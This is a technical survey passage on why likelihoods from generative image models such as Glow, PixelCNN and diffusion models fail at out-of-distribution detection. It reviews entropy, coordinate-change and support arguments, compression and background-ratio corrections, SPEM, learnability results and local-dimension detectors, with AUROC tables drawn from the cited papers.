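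The identity concerns averages, but a detector must classify individual inputs. Let μ be the average log-likelihood of the novel inputs minus that of the familiar ones, and let σ² be the sum of the two variances. If μ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a value lies far from its mean, implies that a random novel input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the shrunken Gaussian samples, μ is 292 and σ² is about 2,544, so this probability is at least 97% and the AUROC is at most 0.03.

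The same identity shows how the typicality test can miss novel inputs. If they have lower entropy than the familiar data, and the model's poor fit to them makes up the difference, their likelihoods can look normal.

### What flows learn from photographs

A dataset's entropy is the same for every model, but some models fit unfamiliar images better than others. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue, as mentioned earlier, that flows mostly learn local relations between pixels that hold in almost any photograph. Flows can learn to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by explicitly training them to do so. Ordinary training never requires this, because it uses only the familiar images.

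They explain the preference for local relations through the coupling layers of RealNVP, the flow that Glow builds on. These layers, described earlier, use a visible part a of the image to transform the masked part b, which here becomes

(b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

A large s raises the likelihood by increasing the volume term. But it also magnifies b + t(a), which moves the result away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where −t(a) accurately predicts the masked pixels.

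We can calculate the trade-off for one masked pixel value in a single layer. If the typical prediction error is e, the average contribution to the log-likelihood is s − ½e² exp(2s), plus a constant. This is largest when exp(s) = 1/e, which gives −ln e − ½, plus the same constant. Halving the error therefore adds ln 2 nats, or one bit. By this rough calculation, we would expect Glow's gap of 1.075 bits per dimension if the typical error were about half as large for pixels in house numbers as for pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs.

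Kirichenko and colleagues examined the layers of a small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST to see whether this happens. The layers mask alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every masked pixel has visible neighbours. They predicted the masked pixels well in MNIST digits too, although the model had not been trained on digits. The values of s were especially large in plain backgrounds and other areas of one colour, where a pixel almost certainly matches its neighbours. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet processed a CelebA face in much the same way as an ImageNet photograph.

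They then used masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image, which removes most of the visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. But the second and third layers reproduced the masked halves almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained only on clothing can't infer the top of a digit from its bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect it also happens with the usual masks.

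The flow's output also retains some of the visual structure of its input. The output looks like noise at first, partly because developers add random noise to the pixel values. When Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the outputs over 40 draws of this noise, the edges of the original image became visible. The tests for white noise in the previous section detect this kind of structure.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) similarly found that low-level features dominate the likelihoods computed by convolutional networks, which apply the same local pattern detectors across the whole image.

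These experiments support the argument for flows with coupling layers, but other models show the reversal too. A similar argument probably applies to autoregressive models, which also assign high likelihood to images whose earlier pixels predict later ones. The reversal doesn't require a neural network, since the single Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 also produces it.

Based on this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues made local prediction harder by narrowing the networks that compute s and t, which limits how much information those networks can pass on. Flows with narrower networks separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST better than the standard flow did. They note that the properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

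### Subtracting the compressed size

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of simplicity across twelve image sets. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, blank images again had the highest likelihoods and noise the lowest. Three greyscale sets with mostly black backgrounds ranked just below the blank images, and traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet ranked just above the noise.

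A more controlled test used random noise averaged over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Only the block size differed between these images, so this is good evidence that simplicity itself raises the likelihood.

They measured the simplicity of ordinary images with lossless compressors, which shrink a file without losing information. An ideal measure would be the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, but no algorithm can compute that in general. The size of the compressed file gives an upper bound on that length.

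Across three compressors and two models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood were between −0.90 and −0.96. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, they were between −0.75 and −0.78. These correlations were calculated across all the image sets together, including blank images and noise, and such extremes can make a correlation look stronger than it is among ordinary photographs.

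Their novelty score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension. For example, suppose the model needs 3.4 bits for a familiar photograph and 2.4 for a house number, and the compressor needs 4.6 and 2.9. The plain likelihood makes the house number look more familiar. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives corrected scores of −1.2 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now looks more novel.

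A compressor that reduces an image to n bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2^−n. The score is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, one from the compressor, which is a general model, and one from the model trained on the familiar data. The compressor's probability is a guess at the unknown density of the novel inputs in the Neyman–Pearson ratio.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors, for the corrected score.

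| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Compressed size alone | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
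| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

For SVHN, the likelihood does almost exactly as badly as the compressed size, which uses no training data. But the likelihood doesn't measure only simplicity, since traffic signs and faces usually compress better than CIFAR-10 images, yet usually get a lower likelihood from the models. The subtraction makes this difference easier to see.

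The correction helps much less with images that resemble CIFAR-10 in both content and complexity. With PixelCNN++, it leaves CIFAR-100 near chance and makes Tiny ImageNet harder to detect. Glow's results are also partly inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10's training images instead of its test images. By the same comparison, CIFAR-10's own test images, which should get an AUROC of 0.5, got 0.618 with Glow.

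The result can depend heavily on the compressor. When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the corrected score was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, JPEG2000 gave the highest score, 0.974, and PNG the lowest, 0.787. A developer without OOD examples would struggle to choose among the compressors.

Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models did better, with AUROCs of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 on SVHN for three sizes. They label all three as PNG results, but the figures for the largest model match those they give elsewhere for FLIF. With PNG, the largest model scores 0.787, so model size may have made hardly any difference.

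### Dividing by a background model

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a second density model as the reference instead of a compressor. The paper's main application is identifying bacteria from their DNA. Classifiers can only recognise the bacteria they were trained on, and by one estimate 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. A system that sorts every sequence into a known class could therefore misdiagnose an infection.

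Ren and colleagues trained an autoregressive network on sequences of the four DNA letters from known classes of bacteria. Using its likelihood to detect sequences from other classes gave an AUROC of only 0.626. They found that the likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained none of the patterns that distinguish the known classes.

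Their correction relies on the division into background and semantic parts mentioned earlier. In DNA, these are the overall mix of letters and the patterns that identify a class. The method works as follows:

1. Train a density model on the familiar data.
2. Make altered copies of the data by replacing a random share of the letters or pixel values, usually 10–20%. This destroys much of the semantic structure but preserves the general statistics.
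3. Train a second model, the background model, on the altered copies.
4. Score a new input by its log-likelihood under the first model minus its log-likelihood under the second. A low result indicates novelty.

If the two parts are independent and both models fit the background equally well, the background cancels and only the semantic part affects the score. With PixelCNN++, the score achieved an AUROC of 0.997 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues also report that it outperformed existing detection methods on the bacterial data.

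The method needs a suitable replacement rate. Its developers chose one using other OOD sets, such as the letters in NotMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST experiment, and suggest simulating OOD inputs when no real ones are available. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a reference model trained on 80 million small images from outside the familiar dataset. This avoids altering the data but requires a large collection of the same general type.

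Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that all these ratios remove the entropy of the incoming data. If r is the density of the reference model, the average of ln r − ln p over inputs from Q is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖r)

The entropy H(Q) cancels, but the score now depends on how well the reference model fits the input, so a novel input can still look familiar if the reference fits it very badly.

This causes serious failures in some experiments. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, reran both corrections with ResFlow, another normalizing flow, and obtained these AUROCs:

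| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Compression score | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |

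Both corrections greatly improve detection of SVHN by a model trained on CIFAR-10. But for a model trained on MNIST digits, the plain likelihood already detects clothing almost perfectly, and both corrections reverse the ranking. Clothing must take so many more bits than digits under the reference that the subtraction more than cancels the difference in likelihood. Serrà and colleagues could not have noticed this problem, because they trained only on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

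These reruns may understate how much the corrections can help. Kim and Yoon, who were proposing a rival method, used PNG, the weakest compressor on SVHN, and fixed the replacement rate at 20%. Their flow, trained on Fashion-MNIST, also detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.880, although Glow's likelihood fails on this pair. But a developer who doesn't know whether future novel inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data can't tell from that data whether a correction will help.

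### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon, who co-wrote the study of tabular data, tried to raise the entropy of novel inputs instead of subtracting it. They first added Gaussian noise only to SVHN images, which wouldn't be possible in practice because nobody knows in advance which inputs are novel. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

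That is only about 2.6 of the 256 pixel levels, but it is enough because of the entropy identity. Gaussian noise of this strength has an entropy of 3.4 bits per dimension, and adding it independently to images gives a distribution with at least that much entropy. No model's average negative log-likelihood can be lower than the entropy of its inputs, so the noisy house numbers must average at least 3.4 bits per dimension under any density model. This is close to the 3.464 that CIFAR-10 test images averaged in the 2018 experiment.

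Kim and Yoon prove a slightly stronger bound. If Q′ is the distribution of the noisy inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

H(Q′) ≥ (d/2) ln(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²)

Their practical method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a second network to decide how much noise each input gets:

1. Run every training image through a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and store the resulting feature vectors. The method caps unusually large feature values.
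2. Compute the cosine similarity between the new image's features and each stored vector. This depends on the angle between the vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Call the highest similarity λ.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image. An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16.
4. Use the flow's negative log-likelihood for the noisy image as the novelty score.

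SPEM reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets, including 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But the similarity λ, without any flow, did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs, including 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from the ImageNet network. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that SPEM doesn't outperform similarity alone and present SPEM mainly as a test of the entropy explanation.

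Kim and Yoon also tried discarding the image and giving the flow only noise, whose strength was again set by the similarity. This worked about as well as SPEM, with an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They take this as evidence that entropy matters more to the likelihood than content does. The result shows that the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, but it can't show how the flow would score the image's content, because the flow isn't given the image in this version.

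To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced the real similarities with random values that separated familiar from novel inputs only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For flows trained on SVHN, SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three pairs. That was better than the random similarities alone, but the plain likelihood scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs. When the similarity is unreliable, the added noise can hide novelty that the flow would have detected by itself.

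SPEM is also worse at detecting changes that leave an image about as complex as before. On digits with 15 kinds of artificial damage, it scored above 0.96 for the eleven kinds that add noise, blur, lines or similar effects. It scored 0.62 for rotated digits, 0.70 for sheared or shifted ones and 0.77 for rescaled ones.

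## Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether the failures on images would disappear if the density were exactly right. Some argue that density depends on how the inputs are recorded, so even the true density can rank them badly. Others argue that the true density would work, and that the models are wrong in regions where training barely constrains them.

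### How a change of coordinates reverses a ranking

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) start from the plausible requirement that, with unlimited data and computing power, how an input is classified should not depend on the format that records it. A perfect classifier, for example, could recognise a dog equally well from pixel values or from an encrypted copy of them. Density scores do depend on the format, as the earlier pressure example showed.

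Suppose a factory makes cube-shaped crystals with edges up to 1 mm long, and the density of the edge length x is 2x. The factory could instead record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³. Each measurement determines the other two. To get the density of the area or volume, we divide the density of x by the rate at which that measurement changes with x, which is 2x for the area and 3x² for the volume.

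| Crystal | Density of edge length | Density of face area | Density of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of 0.2 mm | 0.4 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Edge of 0.8 mm | 1.6 | 1 | 0.83 |

Even with exactly correct densities, a detector that flags low density rates the small crystal as more novel if it uses edge lengths, and the large one if it uses volumes. If it uses face areas, it rates them as equally novel.

The probability mass stays the same, since about 0.8% of crystals have edges between 0.19 and 0.21 mm whichever measurement the factory records.

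The face area example generalizes. For any positive density on a convex region, in any number of dimensions, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density uniform. The likelihood score and the typicality test then give the same result for every input.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Choose a continuous function s(x) that always stays above some positive minimum. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last one with

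z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The quantity inside the integral is positive, so z_D always rises with x_D and the change is invertible. It expands volume by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). For a small colour image, changing one of the 3,072 values is enough. For example, s could be 0.1 inside a ball of ordinary inputs and 1 everywhere else, with a smooth transition. If the ball holds less than half the probability, both the likelihood score and the typicality test flag the ordinary inputs inside it as novel.

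This construction is contrived, but simpler changes can also have large effects. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a camera stores their squares. This divides the density by 2x for each pixel value x. If one image is twice as bright as another in every value, its log density therefore falls by one bit per dimension more than the darker image's. For comparison, the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiments was 1.075 bits per dimension. Real cameras also apply brightness curves, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that manufacturers tune sensors and processing for purposes unrelated to novelty detection.

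Requiring the new coordinates to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not settle the ranking either. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can swap any two inputs and leave the overall distribution unchanged. In the proof, the first step maps the distribution to a uniform one. The second rotates points around the midpoint between the two inputs. The rotation is half a turn at the inputs' distance from the midpoint and shrinks to zero farther out. Rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original distribution. A flow could therefore map familiar images to a perfect Gaussian and still place either of two images near the centre. This is a problem for detectors that score the transformed point without the volume term.

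### Does this explain the failures on images?

The argument shows that even a correct density is not guaranteed to detect novel inputs. It does not by itself explain the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because nobody has shown that the true density of CIFAR-10 over ordinary pixel values is high at images of house numbers.

The results for PixelCNN are a further difficulty, because PixelCNN gives each image a probability instead of a density, and relabelling the images does not change their probabilities. Yet it still gave house numbers higher probabilities than photographs. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their formula does not apply directly to discrete data, but reply that the choice of categories is equally arbitrary. For example, putting two similar inputs in one category adds their probabilities together, and a text's probability depends on how the developer splits it into tokens.

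Le Lan and Dinh give an example with 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about 16 are white, and one or two are a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but a density detector flags only the dark grey. The near-black pixels are 1,000 times as common as the white ones and are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space, so both groups have the same density. Le Lan and Dinh treat missing the white pixels as a failure, but the grey pixels are about ten times rarer than the white ones, so it is not obvious that the detector is wrong.

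They suggest scoring inputs by a ratio of two densities. Suppose defective crystals have edge lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 mm, so their density is 1. The familiar density divided by the defective density is 0.4 for the small crystal and 1.6 for the large one. If the factory records volumes instead, the defective densities become 8.33 and 0.52, but the ratios are still 0.4 and 1.6, because the change of coordinates divides both densities for a given crystal by the same factor. To use this ratio, the developer has to specify how novel inputs are distributed. Using the density alone amounts to choosing the uniform distribution, as explained earlier.

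### No score detects every kind of novelty

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a detector needs assumptions about novel inputs. Their impossibility proof, which Jaziri and colleagues later extended, uses the construction described earlier. It creates a novel distribution by changing how common inputs are within a group that shares a score, while keeping the group's total probability the same. Every threshold then flags the same share of inputs from the training and novel distributions, so the AUROC is 0.5, even if the score uses the exact training distribution.

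For example, suppose a familiar source produces four inputs with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, and the detector uses these probabilities as its score. A novel source produces the first two inputs with the same probabilities, the third with probability 0.3, and the fourth never. A detector that flags the two lowest-scoring inputs flags 30% of the inputs from each source.

The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but it has little bearing on house numbers, because the distributions it constructs contain only inputs that the training distribution also produces. One example would be a source that sends only the left-facing dogs from CIFAR-10. Each image is familiar on its own, so a detector that accepts it has arguably made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after researchers specify which OOD distributions matter.

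### Overlapping and separate supports

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the familiar and novel distributions have overlapping supports, no detector can be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either.

Suppose familiar values are uniform between 0 and 1, and novel values are uniform between 0.8 and 1.8. A fifth of the novel values fall in the shared range from 0.8 to 1. The best possible AUROC is 0.98. Scoring by the exact familiar density reaches only 0.90, because that density is the same everywhere between 0 and 1, so values in the shared range get the same score as values below 0.8.

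A model that wrongly puts the density at 1.2 between 0 and 0.8, and at 0.2 between 0.8 and 1, reaches 0.98. A wrong model can therefore detect novelty better than the true density if its errors lower the density where novel inputs are common. The ideal such model is proportional to the true density divided by the density of the novel inputs, which is again the Neyman–Pearson ratio.

Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They needed a distribution with a known density, so they took a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 and treated its generated images as the familiar data. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these images and stopped training early. The smaller model fitted the generated images worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density. But it was better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96, because its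 errors lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the generated images.

If the familiar and novel distributions have separate supports, the true density is positive at every familiar input and zero at every novel one, so scoring inputs by density gives an AUROC of 1. Zhang and colleagues use this to answer Le Lan and Dinh. Changing coordinates multiplies or divides the density by a finite factor, so a density of zero stays zero. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have separate supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

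Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of it. They point out that the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density of either dataset positive everywhere, but this seems to matter little for the likelihood score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level, and a house number differs from the nearest familiar image by 30 levels in every value. The house number's log density is then about 649 bits per dimension below the peak at that familiar image. A detector could easily recognise a density that low, and no ordinary brightness curve would reverse the ranking.

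Other pairs are less clearly separate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain vans, and a slightly blurred photograph could easily have come from the same cameras as a sharp one. Even a detector with a perfect density model would make mistakes on these pairs.

### Can a detector learn the support from examples?

A perfect density model is enough to detect novelty when the supports of the normal and novel data are separate, but a developer has only a finite number of training examples. Learning theorists have asked which assumptions would make a finite sample enough.

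Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the task learnable if a detector's error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. They prove that the task is not learnable if all pairs are allowed. If the two distributions in each pair must have separate supports, the task is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

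Digital images meet this condition because pixel levels are whole numbers. But a detector that accepted only the images it had seen before would reject practically every new photograph of a dog, since there are 256^3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

The results are more favourable if only finitely many training distributions are possible. The task is then learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that might occur with them. Fang and colleagues consider this realistic for far-OOD images, whose content and style are clearly different, but conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work universally.

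Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask for less. They allow any rule at all, and let the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another. Separate supports are still not enough, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite training set fits infinitely many distributions, and the data can't show which of them is the right one. These are the extra assumptions they examined:

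| What is assumed, besides separate supports | Is the task learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | No |
| A gap of more than τ between the supports | Yes |
| A density that changes gradually, for either the familiar or the novel inputs | Yes |
| A convex familiar support | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A convex familiar support, and familiar inputs that have a density | Yes, but with no advance limit on the number of examples |

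Their basic procedure accepts an input only if it could not be novel under any pair of distributions that fits the training data. If the gap τ is known, the procedure accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the oldest distance method has a theoretical justification. The detector still needs training examples close to nearly every familiar input, and the number required can grow exponentially with the dimension.

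Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs in pixel space. It implies that the average of any two familiar images is also familiar, but averaging a photograph of a dog with one of a lorry gives an unfamiliar image that looks like a double exposure.

### Why training does not correct the error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the observed reversals to errors in the models. Models trained on CIFAR-10 fit new CIFAR-10 images well and never seem to generate house numbers, but Zhang and colleagues argue that such models can still assign badly wrong densities to images of house numbers.

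They start with a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones that should have probability zero. A model then moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the novel ones, spread evenly. Each novel image now has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each familiar one. The average negative log-likelihood of familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats. With just 100 novel images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more likely than a familiar image, and the average rises only to 13.8156 nats.

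For image densities, the error can be much smaller. In the 2018 experiments, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, or about 10,641 bits per image. A flow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 on SVHN test images, or about 6,319 bits per image. The log density of house numbers under their own model is therefore about 4,300 bits higher than that of photographs under theirs.

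Suppose we combine the two densities into one model:

m(x) = (1 − 2^−4000) p_CIFAR(x) + 2^−4000 p_SVHN(x)

- **Fit to familiar images.** Mixing in the second density costs a CIFAR-10 image at most about 1.44 × 2^−4000 bits. Standard computer arithmetic can't represent a change that small relative to 10,641 bits.
- **Generated images.** The model draws from the SVHN density with probability 2^−4000, or about 10^−1204, so in practice nobody will ever see it happen.
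- **Likelihood of house numbers.** An average SVHN image needs at most 6,319 + 4,000 = 10,319 bits. This is about 322 bits fewer than an average CIFAR-10 image, so the house number looks more familiar.

Testing on familiar images would not reveal the fault. Even if p_CIFAR were the true density of the photographs, the mixture would be indistinguishable from a perfect model on any realistic test set.

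The CIFAR-10 flow needed about 1,020 more bits per SVHN image than the SVHN flow did. On average, it scored house numbers as if it contained the SVHN density with a weight of 2^−1020. A mixture with that weight would, in practice, never generate a house number. This doesn't mean the flow is such a mixture, but it shows that a reversal of the observed size is compatible with a negligible amount of misplaced probability.

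The same calculation explains why the reversal disappears when SVHN is the familiar data and CIFAR-10 is the novel data. CIFAR-10 images then start with a log density about 4,300 bits lower than SVHN images. A mixture can't close that gap, because the weight on CIFAR-10 would have to exceed 1.

Maximum-likelihood training also encourages this kind of error. The training loss becomes very large when a model gives a training image almost no density, but it barely increases when the model puts a little probability where no training images lie. Zhang and colleagues note that this favours densities that spread too widely.

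Like the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on two datasets at once, PixelCNN++ can learn to separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST if it is also trained to lower the likelihood of MNIST images. Zhang and colleagues found that this training raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new Fashion-MNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

### High density in thin regions

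The mixture shows that a tiny amount of probability is enough, but not what a region with so little probability might look like. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model's density is concentrated in regions that are thin in many directions. These regions have so little volume that they can have a high density but hold almost no probability.

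Their simplest case has two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is shaped like a sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is shaped like a rod, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The rod holds only a small share δ of the probability. The peak density of the rod divided by that of the sheet is

δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

If σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the rod is about ten times as dense as the sheet, though only one sample in a hundred comes from it. Each additional direction in which the rod was thin and the sheet was not would multiply this ratio by 1,000. Images have thousands of directions, so a region can have a high density even if an extremely small share of samples comes from it.

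Kamkari and colleagues describe these shapes by their local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density extends around a point. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the rod. Where this dimension is low, the probability mass in a small ball grows more slowly with the ball's radius. High density with a low local dimension therefore suggests a spike with little mass around it.

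This also explains why the failures occur with simpler images. Images such as house numbers vary in fewer directions than photographs, so a model can give them a high density without ever generating them. More complex images would occupy more volume, so giving them a high density would use up a noticeable share of the probability. The geometry does not explain why the spikes form at house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues attribute that to the local pixel relations that flows learn.

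### Estimating the local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues obtain the estimate from the trained model. Counting nearby training examples would not work, because a novel input has none.

For a flow, they take the matrix of derivatives of the map from the Gaussian to the image. It has one singular value for each dimension, the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks space in a particular direction. In theory none of these values is zero, but many are close to it, so they count only those above a cutoff τ. If there were three values, 3, 0.8 and 10⁻⁷, and the cutoff were 10⁻⁴, the estimate would be 2.

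Estimating the local dimension with a diffusion model starts with making slightly noisy copies of the image, more of them than the image has dimensions. For each copy, the network gives the direction in which the density rises fastest. Near a thin surface, these directions point back towards the surface at right angles to it. The estimate is the total number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions. Around a sheet in three dimensions, all the directions lie along one line, so the local dimension is 3 − 1 = 2.

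The cutoff strongly affects the results. Kamkari and colleagues set it using only familiar images, choosing the value at which the model's average estimate matches one from the nearest neighbours of training images. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for a fixed cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

### The two-threshold rule and its results

The detector flags an input if either its log-likelihood or its local dimension is below a threshold. Neither measure is enough alone. With flow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, local dimension scored 0.936. With the datasets reversed, it scored only 0.014, because photographs have a higher local dimension than house numbers. In that case, the detector flags the photographs because their likelihood is low.

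The table compares AUROCs for the likelihood alone and for the two-threshold rule. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Trained on | OOD images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
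| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |

The rule largely fixes the well-known reversals and keeps the good results in the opposite direction. On the same flow, the correction for compressed size reached 0.835 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but fell to 0.771 when the datasets were swapped.

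It helps much less when the novel images are about as complex as the familiar ones. A model trained on CIFAR-10 still detects CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images at close to chance. Faces are also hard to detect, although a normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for novelty detection, reached 0.887 on them.

The figures for two thresholds are optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC from the best pairs of thresholds they found on labelled test images, including the OOD ones. Setting one threshold very low effectively switches that measure off, so the combined rule can hardly do worse than the likelihood alone. A developer without OOD inputs would have to decide in advance how to divide the false alarms between the two measures.

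Adding a second threshold doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced the local dimension with the steepness of the log-density, the flow reached only 0.722 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They also warn that their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods. The rule may still work, because only the ranking of the estimates has to be right.

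### What remains in dispute

One experiment by Kamkari and colleagues comes close to testing a perfect density directly. A flow's density is by definition the correct density for the images it generates. They treated generated images as familiar and real images from another dataset as novel. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.014, even lower than with real photographs. For a flow trained on MNIST, its own generated digits scored 0.007 against Fashion-MNIST, although real digits scored 1.000. (Their figures for diffusion models are less reliable, since two tables in the paper give very different values for some of the same pairs.)

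The result varies between flows. When generated CIFAR-10 images were tested against CelebA, Kamkari and colleagues' flow scored 0.239, while the published Glow model that Zhang and colleagues used scored 0.96. But the lowest scores still show that a correct density can fail completely.

Kamkari and colleagues consider this inconsistent with blaming poor model fit, but that conclusion seems too strong. The mixture above also gives house numbers a higher likelihood than its own typical samples, because of an error in modelling photographs. The density is correct for the generated images, but the support of their distribution includes house numbers. Zhang and colleagues already accept that a perfect density can fail when supports overlap.

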